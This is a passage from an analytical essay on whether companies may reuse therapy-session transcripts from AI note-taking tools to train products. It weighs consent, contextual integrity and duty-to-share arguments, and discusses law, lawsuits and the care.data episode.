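| Whether to delete a copy already kept | Therapist may opt out; effect on earlier copies unclear | Nobody can |

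The client's only real decision, then, is whether to allow transcription. If she wants her therapist to have help with notes but does not want a copy kept, she has to know that the retention setting exists and persuade the therapist to change it. SimplePractice makes the change easier, since a therapist can switch retention off for one client or one session.

Therapists could defend the arrangement by saying that they know their clients and will protect them, and many will. But therapists have a small interest of their own in leaving retention on, because better notes save them work, and SimplePractice promotes retention to them on that basis.

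### Talkspace's claim of consent

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce profile describes the data behind Talkspace's model as patient interactions "that users had consented to share". However, Talkspace's *Notice of Privacy Practices for Members* (2025) allows the company to use de-identified health information for any purpose, including developing AI tools, "without your further authorization or consent".

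The two statements are compatible if consent means accepting the terms on joining. In its July 2025 privacy policy, Talkspace asks people not to use the service if they are uncomfortable with how it uses information, including for product development. Proof News noted that US residents, unlike Europeans, can't opt out of such processing, though they can request deletion. Anyone who refuses has to find therapy elsewhere, which is a lot to ask of someone whose employer or insurer pays for Talkspace. Jodi Halpern, a psychiatrist and bioethicist at Berkeley, said that users of such platforms "just click it," whereas human therapists are trained in informed consent.

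Timing weakens the claim further. Talkspace's data go back to 2012, and the company reserves the right to change its notice and apply the new terms to everything it already holds. A patient who left years ago may never have seen the 2025 wording.

Talkspace seeks separate written authorization before disclosing identifiable health information in research studies, and under the November 2026 policy for its chatbot Tee, it gets explicit permission before sending users' personal information to outside AI services. It could have asked therapy patients for similar permission to train AI on their sessions. Unless it did so without saying so publicly, the reported consent was patients' acceptance of its terms.

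### Opt-in, opt-out and consent to future uses

A patient who does nothing is excluded from training under an opt-in rule and included under an opt-out rule. In *Protecting your practice* (2025), Upheal described its own rule as opt-in for both client and clinician, and reported that its competitor Freed included clients by default and might limit some features for users who opted out. The comparison was advertising, so it needs checking against the rivals' current terms.

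Opt-out can be fair when people know about the default and can easily change it. SimplePractice tells new users about retention during setup, which meets that standard for therapists but not for patients, who may not be told at all. Similar defaults have also been challenged in court in other industries. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists a proposed class action accusing the design-software company Figma of changing its terms and enrolling customers in AI training by default.

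Consent also varies in how much it covers. With broad consent, a patient agrees once to a range of future uses under stated rules. Biobanks, which store tissue and health data for research, often use broad consent, usually with an ethics committee that reviews each project. If a software company has no equivalent committee, patients who give it broad consent for future uses mostly have to trust the company.

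Tiered consent lets patients choose which uses of their sessions to allow. A patient might let staff test the note-writing tool on her transcript but not let anyone train a companion system on it. This comes closest to what autonomy seems to require, although a long list of options would defeat its purpose if patients stopped reading it.

Under dynamic consent, the patient has an account where she can change her choices, and the company contacts her when it has a new use in mind. This is incompatible with de-coupling, as is Upheal's promise of deletion on request. Messages about old therapy might also reach a shared inbox.

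A more modest arrangement would avoid much of this trouble. Headway already keeps the full transcript for about 30 days. During that period, when the client knows what she said, Headway could offer her a short menu of choices, then remove the transcript's link to her once she had answered.

### Patients who find it hard to refuse

Patients depend on their therapists and often want their approval, which makes it hard to refuse freely. In the article on The Markup's site, Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a social worker and union steward at Kaiser, told American Community Media that patients often hear that the tool reduces burnout and gives clinicians more time with their families. She thinks this makes them feel guilty about declining. Her colleague Ligia Pacheco refused the tool as a patient after her doctor announced plans to use it. The doctor stopped, but Pacheco sensed discomfort afterwards and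 later changed doctors. Kaiser maintains that nobody is recorded without consent. Two critics' accounts cannot show how common such pressure is, but Pacheco's experience shows that refusing can strain a patient's relationship with a doctor even when the doctor respects the refusal.

Therapists can be under pressure too. Marcucci-Morris said that managers recommend the tool to clinicians facing discipline over late paperwork. A clinician in that position would find it hard to present refusal to patients as an easy option.

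Separating permission to record from permission to reuse would help here. A therapist will know if a patient has refused recording, because the tool stays off, but she doesn't need to know if the patient has refused reuse. The company could ask the patient about reuse privately, outside the session, and not tell the therapist the answer. The patient could then refuse without worrying about how her therapist would react.

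### People whom nobody asked

In couples, family and group therapy, the therapist should ask everyone present for consent, because all of them speak. Headway hopes to use de-identified transcripts to extend its tool to couples and groups, so getting everyone's consent will matter more. If one partner refuses reuse, the company should discard the whole transcript, because what the other partner says still reveals a good deal about the one who refused. A parent normally decides for a young child, though the child may be talking about that parent.

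People whom clients mention in therapy are a harder case. In Headway's invented example, a client describes her breakup with Mike. Her therapist cannot ask Mike's permission without revealing that she is in therapy and talks about him. Ordinary therapy does not need his permission because the client could hardly get help without describing her life, but a company that uses the session to improve its product can't give that reason.

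The client's consent may be necessary for using the transcript, but it is not enough, because it releases the therapist from a duty to the client without settling what anyone owes to Mike. The client is free to describe their relationship without his permission, as people do when they write memoirs about their relatives. But Mike can read a memoir and dispute it, whereas he will probably never learn about the transcript. He therefore needs protection that doesn't depend on her consent, such as the removal of his name and of passages mainly about him, and limits on what the company may build.

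### Professional codes and state law

The main professional codes are clearer about recording than about reuse. The 2017 version of the American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to get permission from everyone they record. They must also discuss foreseeable uses of the information their work generates, and do so again when circumstances change. A psychologist who switches on transcript retention can foresee the reuse, so she should raise it. The National Association of Social Workers' 2021 code requires informed consent to recording. The American Counseling Association's 2014 code goes further and requires permission before supervisors, peers or others in training settings review session transcripts. For couples and families, the American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy's 2015 code requires written authorization from each competent person before the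 therapist discloses information outside treatment.

None of these codes mentions training AI, and they partly support the opposing view. The psychologists' code lets a therapist describe a patient in lectures and publications without consent if she takes reasonable steps to disguise the person. But in those cases a professional chooses the case, decides what to change and is responsible for the result. No one makes such judgments about each patient when software strips names from thousands of transcripts.

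Federal law and most states let one party to a conversation record it, so a therapist in those states who records secretly may break her professional code without breaking wiretapping law. About a dozen states, including California and Pennsylvania, generally require everyone to agree.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025), took effect on August 1, 2025. Before a licensed therapist uses AI to help with records of a recorded or transcribed session, she must tell the patient in writing that she will use AI and for what specific purpose, and the patient must give written, specific, voluntary and revocable consent. Accepting broad terms of use does not count, so a click of the kind Talkspace seems to rely on would not be enough for the uses the act covers. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The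 act does not cover physicians, including psychiatrists, but the law firm HeplerBroom reads it as applying to providers anywhere who serve Illinois residents.

The act does not expressly address what a company later does with a de-identified transcript, but it makes the therapist responsible for data use associated with the tool. If she tells a patient that the tool's purpose is to draft notes but leaves data retention on, a regulator could argue that she disclosed only part of the purpose.

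### Lawsuits over recorded visits

Patients have started suing over recorded medical visits, and several of the cases involve Abridge. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*, Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego in late November 2025, alleging that a clinic had recorded his appointment without his consent. He also alleged that the tool automatically added statements to medical charts saying that patients had been told about the recording and had consented (KPBS, 2025). If he is right, his chart recorded a consent he never gave. Holland & Knight's May 2026 survey of AI privacy suits covers his case and a second California case, Stewart v. Kurien.

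On April 8, 2026, patients filed a proposed class action against Sutter Health and MemorialCare in federal court in California, TechTarget reported. They rely on state privacy and medical confidentiality laws and the federal Wiretap Act, according to Feldesman's *Health Care Providers Face Lawsuit Over Use of AI Note-Taking Platform* (2026). In an analysis of a suit over Abridge, the law firm Alston & Bird noted that the plaintiffs claim the violation occurs "at the moment of interception", before anyone stores or uses the data. That argument can help patients who never gave permission to record, but not those who agreed to recording and object only to reuse.

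Two suits reported in November 2026 are at an early stage. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) describes one brought under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) describes the other, which bears more directly on reuse. The plaintiffs allege that Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio let Abridge take recordings offsite and use them to improve its products. Ohio law lets one party to a conversation record it without the others' consent, so the alleged reuse may matter more in that case than the recording.

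Patients may not be able to check what a tool recorded. The American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that, in one of the first rulings on the question, a Washington judge treated exam-room audio as administrative material similar to handwritten notes.

### Uses that nobody can foresee

Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argued in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007) that medicine expects too much of consent. People agree to an action under some description, and that agreement doesn't automatically cover everything else that is true of the action or follows from it. A patient who lets a company "improve its AI features" has not thereby accepted an automated therapist, even if the company would call that a feature. A longer description helps only somewhat, because nobody can list uses that don't exist yet, and few patients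 would read the list. Manson and O'Neill hold that consent waives particular duties in particular circumstances, but cannot replace the remaining duties or the work of holding people to them.

This is a serious objection to broad consent, and to treating a signature as the whole of a patient's protection. It is a weaker objection to narrow consent. If a patient consents only to the uses described to her, she has not agreed to an unforeseen one, and her therapist's duty of confidence still applies. The company would need her consent to the new use before using the transcript that way.

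SimplePractice has already treated therapists this way. When it introduced retention, it left the setting off for existing users so as not to change what they had signed up for. Doing the same for patients would be harder, because once it has de-coupled their transcripts, it cannot find the patients to ask them. It would have to keep to the uses they had accepted or delete the pooled transcripts.

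## The view that the use must fit the norms of therapy

Consent is neither necessary nor sufficient for respecting a patient's privacy. Few people think a therapist wrongs a patient by telling the police, without his consent, that he has threatened someone. The patients who sold recordings of their sessions for $50 agreed to every upload, yet giving the recordings to an anonymous buyer hardly respects the confidentiality of therapy.

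In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) proposed a theory that can explain both cases. Contextual integrity means that information about people moves according to the norms of the setting it came from. She developed the idea to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, which older theories had not explained satisfactorily. It builds on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's view that social life consists of separate spheres with their own standards of justice. In her book *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argued that people mostly want information to flow appropriately rather than not at all. For example, a patient loses no privacy by telling her therapist about an affair, but she would lose a good deal if the therapist told her employer.

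### The five parameters

*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes a flow of information with five parameters, and one has to specify all five before judging the flow. The subject is the person the information is about, the sender passes it on, and the recipient gets it. The type of information might be a diagnosis, a salary or a vote. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, such as "in confidence".

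The sender and recipient matter because of their roles. A doctor receiving information has training and obligations that a stranger lacks. A norm specifies which combinations of the five parameters are acceptable in a given setting. In therapy, for example, a patient tells her therapist about her own feelings, history and relationships, in confidence. If any of the five changes, the new flow may break the norm, as when a priest repeats a confession to a third party.

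Consent is one transmission principle among many. Others include giving notice, returning information in kind, buying or selling it, and disclosing it because the law requires it. A norm may make the subject's consent necessary, sufficient, both or neither. Anyone who judges a use by consent alone is therefore considering one possible value of one parameter. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argued that clearer privacy policies would not fix a system based on notice and consent, because it assumes that people can understand everything relevant when they agree. She wanted substantive rules for each setting about what companies may collect and with whom they may share it.

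These rules get their authority from the purposes of the setting. Health care exists to relieve pain and cure disease, among other things, and confidentiality helps it do so. As Nissenbaum points out, patients who fear that information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors, move from one to another or stay away, which harms their own health and sometimes other people's. So a breach of confidence can damage medicine as a practice as well as the patient. The same reasoning can count against a patient's wishes. For example, it supports reporting infectious diseases to health officials even if she would rather they didn't know.

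### How to judge a new flow

The 2010 book contains a nine-step procedure for judging a new practice. Zimmer (2018) summarizes the first steps as describing the practice in terms of its information flows and identifying the setting. According to Kumar (2024), the first five steps are descriptive, and much of the research that uses the theory neglects the later, prescriptive ones.

*Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, an online guide by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, gives a shorter version. An evaluator identifies the setting, describes the flow with the five parameters, finds the norms that apply and compares the flow with them. If the flow conforms, the analysis ends. If it breaks a norm, it counts as a violation on first inspection, though further evaluation may clear it. If no norm covers the flow, the guide calls this a lacuna, and it also leads to an evaluation.

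The evaluation has three layers. The evaluator first asks who gains and who loses, including in power, then considers moral and political values such as autonomy and fairness, and finally asks whether the flow of information helps or hinders the purposes of the setting. The evaluator favors the established norm by default, because it probably represents a compromise that people have already reached among many interests. Anyone who wants to change the flow has to show that the change does better. Nissenbaum gives no formula for weighing the layers, and she admits that the work is messy and uncertain.

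### One disclosure sent to four places

Suppose a patient tells her therapist that she has started drinking again and is hiding it from her husband. The table lists four places this disclosure could go.

| Parameter | Clinical supervisor | Note-drafting tool | De-identified pool for better notes | Training set of a paid companion system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient, and her husband | The patient, and her husband | The same two people, without their names | The same two people, without their names |
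| Sender | The therapist | The therapist, by switching on the tool | The tool's maker, now acting for itself | The company that holds the transcripts |
| Recipient | A clinician who oversees the therapist's work | The tool's maker and its model supplier, working for the therapist | The maker's own staff | The system's developers, and perhaps its users |
| Type of information | The therapist's account, or part of a recording | Every word of the session | Every word except the identifying details | The same words, as examples of how patients talk and therapists reply |
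| Transmission principle | In confidence, to help treat this patient | In confidence, with her consent, until the note is finished | With the therapist's permission, to improve the tool | On the company's terms, to build something it can sell |

Telling the supervisor adds a recipient, but the flow conforms to the norms of therapy, which already cover supervision. The supervisor also owes the patient confidentiality and is there to improve her treatment. The counselors' ethics code requires permission before supervisors review a transcript. The patient did not choose the supervisor and may speak less freely because of her. That is a reason to tell the patient about supervision but hardly a reason to give it up, since a supervisor may notice that the therapist is handling the drinking badly.

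With the note-drafting tool, both the recipient and the type of information change. A progress note might have recorded a relapse in one line, but the transcript has the whole conversation, including what the patient said about her husband. A court could demand it, or a hacker could steal it. In the tool's favor, the company works for the therapist much as a typist would, and a therapist who isn't composing notes in her head can listen better. The tool would probably fit the norms of therapy if the patient agrees and the company deletes the transcript soon after the therapist signs the note, because the patient's words would then be used only for her care.

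When the company adds de-identified transcripts to its pool, it stops acting for the therapist and keeps the patient's words for its own use. Its staff owe the patient no clinical duty, and she may get nothing in return. The best defense is that the pool still serves therapy. Therapists have long improved their work by discussing disguised cases, and better notes help other patients in the same kind of care. The purposes of therapy could justify this breach of its norms, but only if the use stays narrow, the company keeps the transcripts for a limited time and patients know about it. SimplePractice's pool falls short because patients may never hear of it and nobody can remove a transcript.

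The companion system is the use furthest from what the patient was doing when she spoke. Her disclosure becomes part of a product for strangers, and the product may compete with her therapist. If patients came to expect this, some would stop mentioning the drinking, which would make therapy worse and leave the company with less candid sessions to train on. In the system's favor, health care exists to relieve suffering, and many people have no therapist. A system that responds like a good therapist could relieve their suffering for about $20 a month.

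The presumption is against this flow. To overcome it, the company would need evidence that the system helps people, that it could not build one as good from other material, and that patients would go on speaking freely. Even then, an evaluator could object that it is unfair for the company to collect the income while patients supply the sessions.

Talkspace's suicide-risk model was also trained on patients' messages, but with their consent and to benefit patients in the same kind of care. That flow of information is much easier to justify than the one behind a companion system, even though both involve training.

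### Why a lawful, de-identified flow can still be wrong

De-identification changes what the recipient can learn about the subject, but it doesn't change the recipient or the transmission principle. If patients speak on the understanding that their words will go only to people involved in their care, a software company is still the wrong recipient when the names are removed. *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) describes anonymization and informed consent as the two procedures on which privacy protection had relied for 40 years, and argues that both have inherent limits.

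A good reply to this is that contextual integrity concerns personal information, and if nobody can work out whom a transcript is about, it arguably has no subject and the theory does not apply. But the company holds an identifiable transcript before it removes the names, so making a copy for itself is already a use of personal information. Therapy may also still be affected, because a patient who dislikes the thought of strangers reading her words may hold back even if they will never know who she is. If de-identification worked perfectly, the case against the pool would rest on these two points, and it would be weaker than the case against passing on a transcript with her name.

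Being lawful doesn't make a use fit the norms of therapy either. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, give the example of photographing a stranger on a train, which may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. Laws can follow a community's norms, but they can also lag behind or conflict with them. HIPAA permits sharing de-identified records, but that doesn't mean patients could reasonably have expected it.

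But the five parameters have a gap, because use is not one of them. A company could switch its pool of transcripts from improving notes to training a companion system without sending them to anyone new. The table treats use as part of the transmission principle, where it is easy to miss. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged making use a separate parameter, and Nissenbaum wrote that she was increasingly persuaded. She was thinking partly of takeovers, which can give a company data it could not have received by an ordinary transfer. When UHS bought Talkspace, it gained control of a company that held years of patients' messages, without any of those messages having to be transferred.

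### Who receives a session used for training

A supervisor has a role and can keep a secret. The recipient is less obvious when a company trains a model on a session and the model then answers millions of people. Identifying the people who receive information is clearer than calling the model the recipient. The developers receive the transcript, whatever the model does later, while users receive only what the model passes on to them. At a 2026 PrivaCI symposium on contextual integrity, several speakers warned that describing AI as an "agent" can hide who is acting, whose interests it serves and where the data go.

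Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) took a strict view of that second flow in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* They argued that a model preserves privacy only if nobody can find or infer a person's information outside the setting where she expected it to appear. Training a model for public use on text that its writers did not intend to be public therefore violates their expectations. In one of their examples, a man in crisis texts a helpline, and the counselor may tell others what he wrote only if he might endanger himself or somebody else. They added that the Crisis Text Line, a real helpline, had admitted sharing such data to help a for-profit company train language models for customer service. In the terms of the table, the words had moved from a crisis service to a business uninvolved in the texters' care.

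This view is too strict if the model has learned only general patterns. Somebody who asks a companion system for help with drinking learns nothing about any particular patient, even if thousands of sessions shaped the answer. The same is true of a client whose therapist draws on her experience with other patients. But if the system repeats the story of the woman who was hiding her drinking from her husband, the user has received that story. How much of the public counts as a recipient therefore depends on how much the model has memorized. Brown and colleagues would answer that a failure to extract a secret today proves little, since extraction methods keep improving. That is a reason for caution, but it does not show that every trained model discloses its training text.

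They also explain why the usual technical protections work poorly for conversation. In their example, Alice texts Bob about her divorce, and he asks who will get the kids. If Alice's message is deleted, Bob's reply still reveals the divorce, and he may also have told Charlie. Therapy transcripts have the same problem because therapists constantly repeat and rephrase what patients tell them.

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much a trained model can depend on any one record. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. A training procedure A meets the guarantee at level ε if, for every set S of possible models,

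Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S].

With a small ε, the company would have been almost as likely to end up with the same model if it had left the record out. But a secret can appear in several records, and for k records the guarantee weakens from ε to kε. Suppose a company treats everything from one patient as a single record and sets ε at 1. Including her record can then make a given result at most 2.7 times as likely. If she tells her therapist about an affair and her husband describes it to his own therapist on the same platform, including both records can make a result at most 7.4 times as likely. The guarantee still holds for each record, but it is weaker for the affair, which is what the patient wants to keep private.

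Brown and colleagues doubt that consent is enough, because even experts only partly understand what models retain, and because most secrets belong to more than one person. They conclude that developers should train language models on text that people meant to be public. They also see promise in fine-tuning a model on someone's private text for that person's use alone. For instance, a patient could have a system that is fine-tuned on her own sessions and that only she can use.

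Their paper is from 2022, and its claim that models grasp context poorly is out of date, but its argument about training data doesn't depend on that claim. Even if a model is very good at keeping private information confidential, whoever supplied that information for training may have had no right to share it.

A more serious weakness is that the argument goes straight from a broken expectation to a ban. On Nissenbaum's theory, a breach calls for an evaluation, which might find the new flow acceptable. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu found this evaluation missing from all nine papers they reviewed, which apply contextual integrity to language models, mostly to test whether chatbots and AI agents reveal secrets in conversation. Seven of the papers described flows with all five parameters, but all nine substituted something else for norms, such as statutes, general rules about sharing as little as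 possible, or people's answers to surveys. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu consider surveys a reasonable starting point but do not think a preference is enough to establish a norm. A company that defended training on sessions by citing HIPAA, or a poll in which most patients didn't mind, would be making a similar mistake.

Training also allows a company to infer things about people whose sessions it never held. A model that has learned to detect suicide risk from patients' messages can assess a stranger's messages too. Nissenbaum argues that such an inference needs its own evaluation, because a company entitled to the raw data is not necessarily entitled to everything it can derive from them. Her best-known example is the retailer Target, which used purchase records to infer which customers were pregnant. A warning about suicide risk serves a patient's treatment if it goes to her therapist, but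 not if it goes to her employer, even if the employer obtained her messages lawfully.

### Disputed norms

Critics doubt that evaluators could agree on which norms apply. Prégent (2025), in *Why You Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, discusses Nissenbaum's comparison between searching the web and using a library. Librarians keep borrowing records strictly confidential, so by this comparison search engines should do the same with people's searches. But after September 11, 2001, the USA Patriot Act gave the government access to library records, and an evaluator could have taken that as the prevailing norm. She could also have compared search engines with newspapers or the Yellow Pages, where information is open to all. Prégent thinks an evaluator with bad intentions could choose whichever comparison gave the result she wanted.

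People also disagree about the purpose of health care. Nissenbaum holds that American health care exists to relieve suffering and promote health. Prégent replies that, since it runs largely as a market, one could equally argue that its dominant values are efficiency and getting treatments to patients quickly. That description would suit a company that sells a companion system.

This criticism is weaker for therapy than for web search. Professional codes, consent forms and the special protection of psychotherapy notes all support a strong norm of confidentiality, and few therapists would dispute it. The disagreement is about how far the norm extends. A company could say that its pool follows the custom of publishing disguised cases, while a patient could say that her therapist promised to keep the content of sessions confidential. Both would be citing a real norm, so the theory doesn't clearly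 settle whether the pool is acceptable, though it does show what they disagree about. The companion system is a clearer case, because neither norm permits selling a product built from patients' sessions.

Prégent also objects to judging one setting by the norms of another, since the norms of a library, for example, grew out of the purposes of libraries. A maker of companion systems might similarly argue that the norms of therapy don't bind it because it sells a consumer product. That may be a fair point about what users tell the system, but it doesn't apply to the training data, because the patients whose sessions the company used were in therapy when they spoke.

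### Settings that have no norms yet

Prégent's main objection is that contextual integrity can assess the most important technologies only in retrospect. Some inventions, such as the contraceptive pill and the World Wide Web, changed people's norms and values so much that the old ones stopped being a useful standard before new ones had formed.

Nissenbaum concedes that an evaluator may find no established norm to compare with a new practice. She thinks the evaluator can then describe the flow of information and judge it directly by interests, values and purposes. Prégent doubts that this works if the purposes are changing too. Her objection is strong for general-purpose chatbots. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, note that one system may correct a person's grammar and then advise her on a medical problem, so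 no single set of norms fits everything she types.

The objection that AI can unsettle the norms has much less force for therapy sessions. AI has changed how therapists write their notes, but patients still go to therapists for help and expect them to keep what they hear confidential. An evaluator can judge the use of session data against that expectation, though she might lose that standard if most people came to get this kind of help from software.

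### Favoring custom

A theory that starts from established norms may justify whatever people are used to, which could harm patients if norms change. SimplePractice's default retention is too new to count as an established custom. After ten years, patients might expect it, and a company could then claim that its pool conforms to the norms of therapy. As Prégent recounts, the legal scholar Lisa Austin raised this problem in 2003: once people have grown used to surveillance, the theory seems to give no grounds for objecting to it.

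Nissenbaum answers that the presumption can be overturned, and that an evaluator may examine old norms as critically as new practices. She accepts that some norms survive because they suit the powerful. Her answer works only if somebody does the evaluation, but the shorter procedure ends as soon as a flow of information conforms to existing norms. One remedy is to add a condition that does not change with custom. Schaub (2026), presenting work with Kat Roemmich and Kirsten Martin, proposes that a flow is permissible only if it is appropriate to its setting and secures people's dignity.

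Custom can also prevent improvements. Van de Poel (2022), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, worries that contextual integrity will give poor guidance when morality needs to change. He was responding to O'Neill (2022), who thinks, in *Contextual Integrity as a General Conceptual Tool for Evaluating Technological Change*, that a presumption in favor of existing practice is sensible as long as there is a way to re-examine it. O'Neill replied the following year that the approach can balance caution against the need for change.

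The case for keeping therapy's existing confidentiality rules depends largely on whose interests they reflect. Patients and therapists worked out these rules between them, and the rules suit both groups well. People who could never get a therapist had no part in making them and may have the most to gain from changing them.

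## The view that sessions should serve other patients

If confidentiality prevents researchers from studying what therapists say and how patients respond, they will be slower to learn what helps, and later patients will get worse treatment than they could have had. Several bioethicists have concluded that patients have a duty to let others learn from their health records. They were writing about medical records in general, not word-for-word therapy transcripts, and they attached conditions to this duty that matter a great deal here.

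### The learning health system

Since the 1970s, American research ethics has sharply distinguished research, which needs ethical oversight, from ordinary care, which doesn't. In *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System*, Faden, Kass and colleagues (2013) want to drop that distinction. In a learning health care system, an idea they take from the Institute of Medicine, hospitals and clinics continually use lessons from the care they give to improve it. One of their examples is an intensive care program that prevented bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes placed in large veins). The program saved thousands of lives, yet concerns about research oversight nearly stopped its expansion, while few people raised concerns about the roughly 30,000 Americans dying needlessly of such infections each year.

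They propose seven obligations. Six fall on the professionals and institutions that run and pay for health care: to respect patients' rights and dignity, respect clinicians' judgment, give each patient the best care, spare patients nonclinical risks, reduce unjust inequalities and keep learning. The seventh falls on patients, who should help improve care, a duty that research ethics has not traditionally recognized.

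The patient has a duty to take part in learning activities that can ethically go ahead without her express consent, but she only has to consider those that need it. Which activities need consent depends partly on what is at stake for her. Faden and colleagues think a hospital may study how often to repeat a simple laboratory test without violating anyone's rights, since few patients have deep values about that. A patient is more likely to care deeply about how her account of her marriage or childhood is used. A learning health system might therefore ask for patients' consent before using a full transcript, but not before counting how many of them finished treatment.

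### The duty of easy rescue

Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, start from Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by who can save the child by getting muddy ought to do it. They extend this duty to groups and apply it to health records. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If many people can each act at small cost, and together bring others a large benefit, each of them ought to act.
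2. Research on health records can bring large benefits, including saved lives.
3. A record already exists, so contributing it costs the patient only a small added risk that private information will leak.
4. Patients therefore ought to let researchers use their records.
5. Asking for permission would spoil part of the benefit, because people who agree differ from people who refuse.
6. If the risk is minimal, preventing that loss outweighs the patient's claim to be asked.

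They conclude that researchers may use records without consent when the risk is minimal and the research has significant public value.

The evidence for the fifth premise is fairly good. In a review that Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite, only about half of patients consented to research, and the type of consent affected who took part. When the Hamburg Cancer Registry began requiring consent, registrations fell by 70%. Mark Rothstein and Abigail Shoben argue that the resulting distortion is usually small and that statisticians can correct for much of it. Other researchers replied that nobody can know how large it is, because they can't observe the outcomes of people who refuse.

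The third premise is much weaker for therapy transcripts. To show that the risk is minimal, Porsdam Mann and colleagues used US breach reports to estimate that a person's chance of having a record breached at a health care provider was about 1 in 5,000 per year. They compared this with everyday risks such as driving. But they left out breaches at providers' contractors, reasoning that such companies do not carry out health research. Makers of documentation tools are such contractors. Counting all the breaches in their data, which run to April 2016, raises the figure to about 1 in 300. Those breaches involved ordinary medical records, and removing names from transcripts should reduce the harm from a leak. Still, the original comparison doesn't cover companies that store therapy sessions.

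They also name mental health as a topic on which a breach is more likely to cause harm. For research that carries more than minimal risk, they want researchers to reduce the risk if they can, for instance by working inside a secure facility. If the risk stays above minimal, researchers should ask for consent wherever practicable. A company could easily ask patients who are still in therapy, so on this account it would usually have to ask them unless it had first made the risk very small.

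Other critics doubt that easy rescue creates a strict enough duty. Ploug (2020), in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research*, argues that no version of it yields a perfect duty to take part, one that leaves people no choice about when and how to help. *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development* limits the related rule of rescue to accident-like situations, in which only immediate action by others can save someone from a serious loss. A future patient who might benefit from a better-trained therapist is not in that position. Her claim on other people's help is more like a charity's, and people may choose which charities to support.

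### A duty that can be enforced

Ballantyne and Schaefer (2018), in *Consent and the ethical duty to participate in health data research*, take it as established that people have a duty to take part in health research. Others have based this duty on beneficence, on fairness to earlier patients whose data improved today's care, or on a civic responsibility to maintain public goods such as medical knowledge. Hardly anyone thinks the state should force competent adults into drug trials, which can injure them and violate their bodily integrity. But research on existing records doesn't touch people's bodies or change the course of their lives, so Ballantyne and Schaefer think a government may enforce the duty for that kind of research.

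Many countries let an ethics committee waive consent if asking patients for it would be impracticable. Ballantyne and Schaefer would drop that condition, even for identifiable records, and have the committee ask whether the research serves the public good. Researchers would have to remove identifying details as far as possible, keep the data secure and face penalties for breaches. The public could read the committee's minutes and search a database of approved studies.

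Ballantyne and Schaefer also limit their proposal to data from public health systems, because taxpayers paid for the data and the results can improve the care that taxpayers receive. They require the results to stay open to all, so sponsors may not censor them and nobody may patent or commercialize them. A company that cites the duty to share data in support of a product would be leaving out the conditions that Ballantyne and Schaefer set for enforcing it.

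### Two uses of the same sessions

Suppose a university team wants to know what therapists do that helps patients. It labels each remark by a therapist in thousands of transcripts as a question, a reflection or advice, and compares the labels with changes in patients' symptoms. It then publishes the results, which any therapist can use.

The duty-to-share arguments apply well to this study. The study aims to improve clinical practice, its benefits would reach patients in general, and the team could do all the work in a secure facility. If a public health service held the transcripts, the study could also meet Ballantyne and Schaefer's conditions. Its benefit is less certain than that of pulling a child from a pond, because therapists may give more advice to patients who are already improving. The team could reduce some of that uncertainty by comparing patients who began with similar symptoms.

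Suppose a company uses the same transcripts to train a companion system and charges $20 a month for it. The system might help many people while placing little burden on each patient whose sessions were used. But the argument then requires a further premise, that the benefit will reach people in need rather than go mainly to the company. The passer-by who owes help to the drowning child doesn't owe it to a business that offers to rescue the child for a fee.

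Defenders can reply that patients benefit from drugs that companies sell at a profit. This is a fair answer if the product works and the people who need it can afford it. Porsdam Mann and colleagues do not rule out profit, but they require significant public health or biomedical value and would have the company use publicly available data if that were enough. Faden and colleagues would ask whether people who are already well off would gain most. Ballantyne and Schaefer's ban on commercializing results would exclude the product.

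The appeal to fairness is also weaker for a companion system. Any patient in therapy has benefited from published research on earlier patients, so she has some reason to contribute to more of it, but she has received nothing comparable from a companion system she has never used. A company could strengthen its case by offering the system free to people who cannot afford therapy, publishing its results, good and bad, and letting public clinics use the model. A low subscription price would help, but less than these steps.

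### Social licence and care.data

In 2014, England tried to use medical records for planning and research without asking patients first. The care.data program would have collected data every month from the records of general practitioners, the family doctors of the National Health Service (NHS). Parliament had authorized the collection, and patients could opt out. *Liminality and the Limits of Law in Health Research Regulation* reports that leaflets went to 26.5 million households. Within weeks, patients and doctors objected so strongly that the NHS suspended the program, and the government later shelved it.

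Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015), in *The social licence for research*, explain the failure of care.data with the idea of a social licence, which grew partly out of debates about mining. A mining company has a social licence when the public accepts what it is doing. Without one, it may face protests and delays even if it obeys every regulation. They argue that care.data had legal authority but never secured a social licence, for three reasons.

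People lacked reasons to trust the program. The leaflet, which could be mistaken for junk mail, explained the benefits of sharing but not the risks, did not include an opt-out form and did not make clear who would get the data. The program also conflicted with patients' expectation that their GPs would keep their records confidential, as they always had. Finally, people were unsure whether it served the public good, because one of its official aims was economic growth and it was unclear what companies would be allowed to do with the data.

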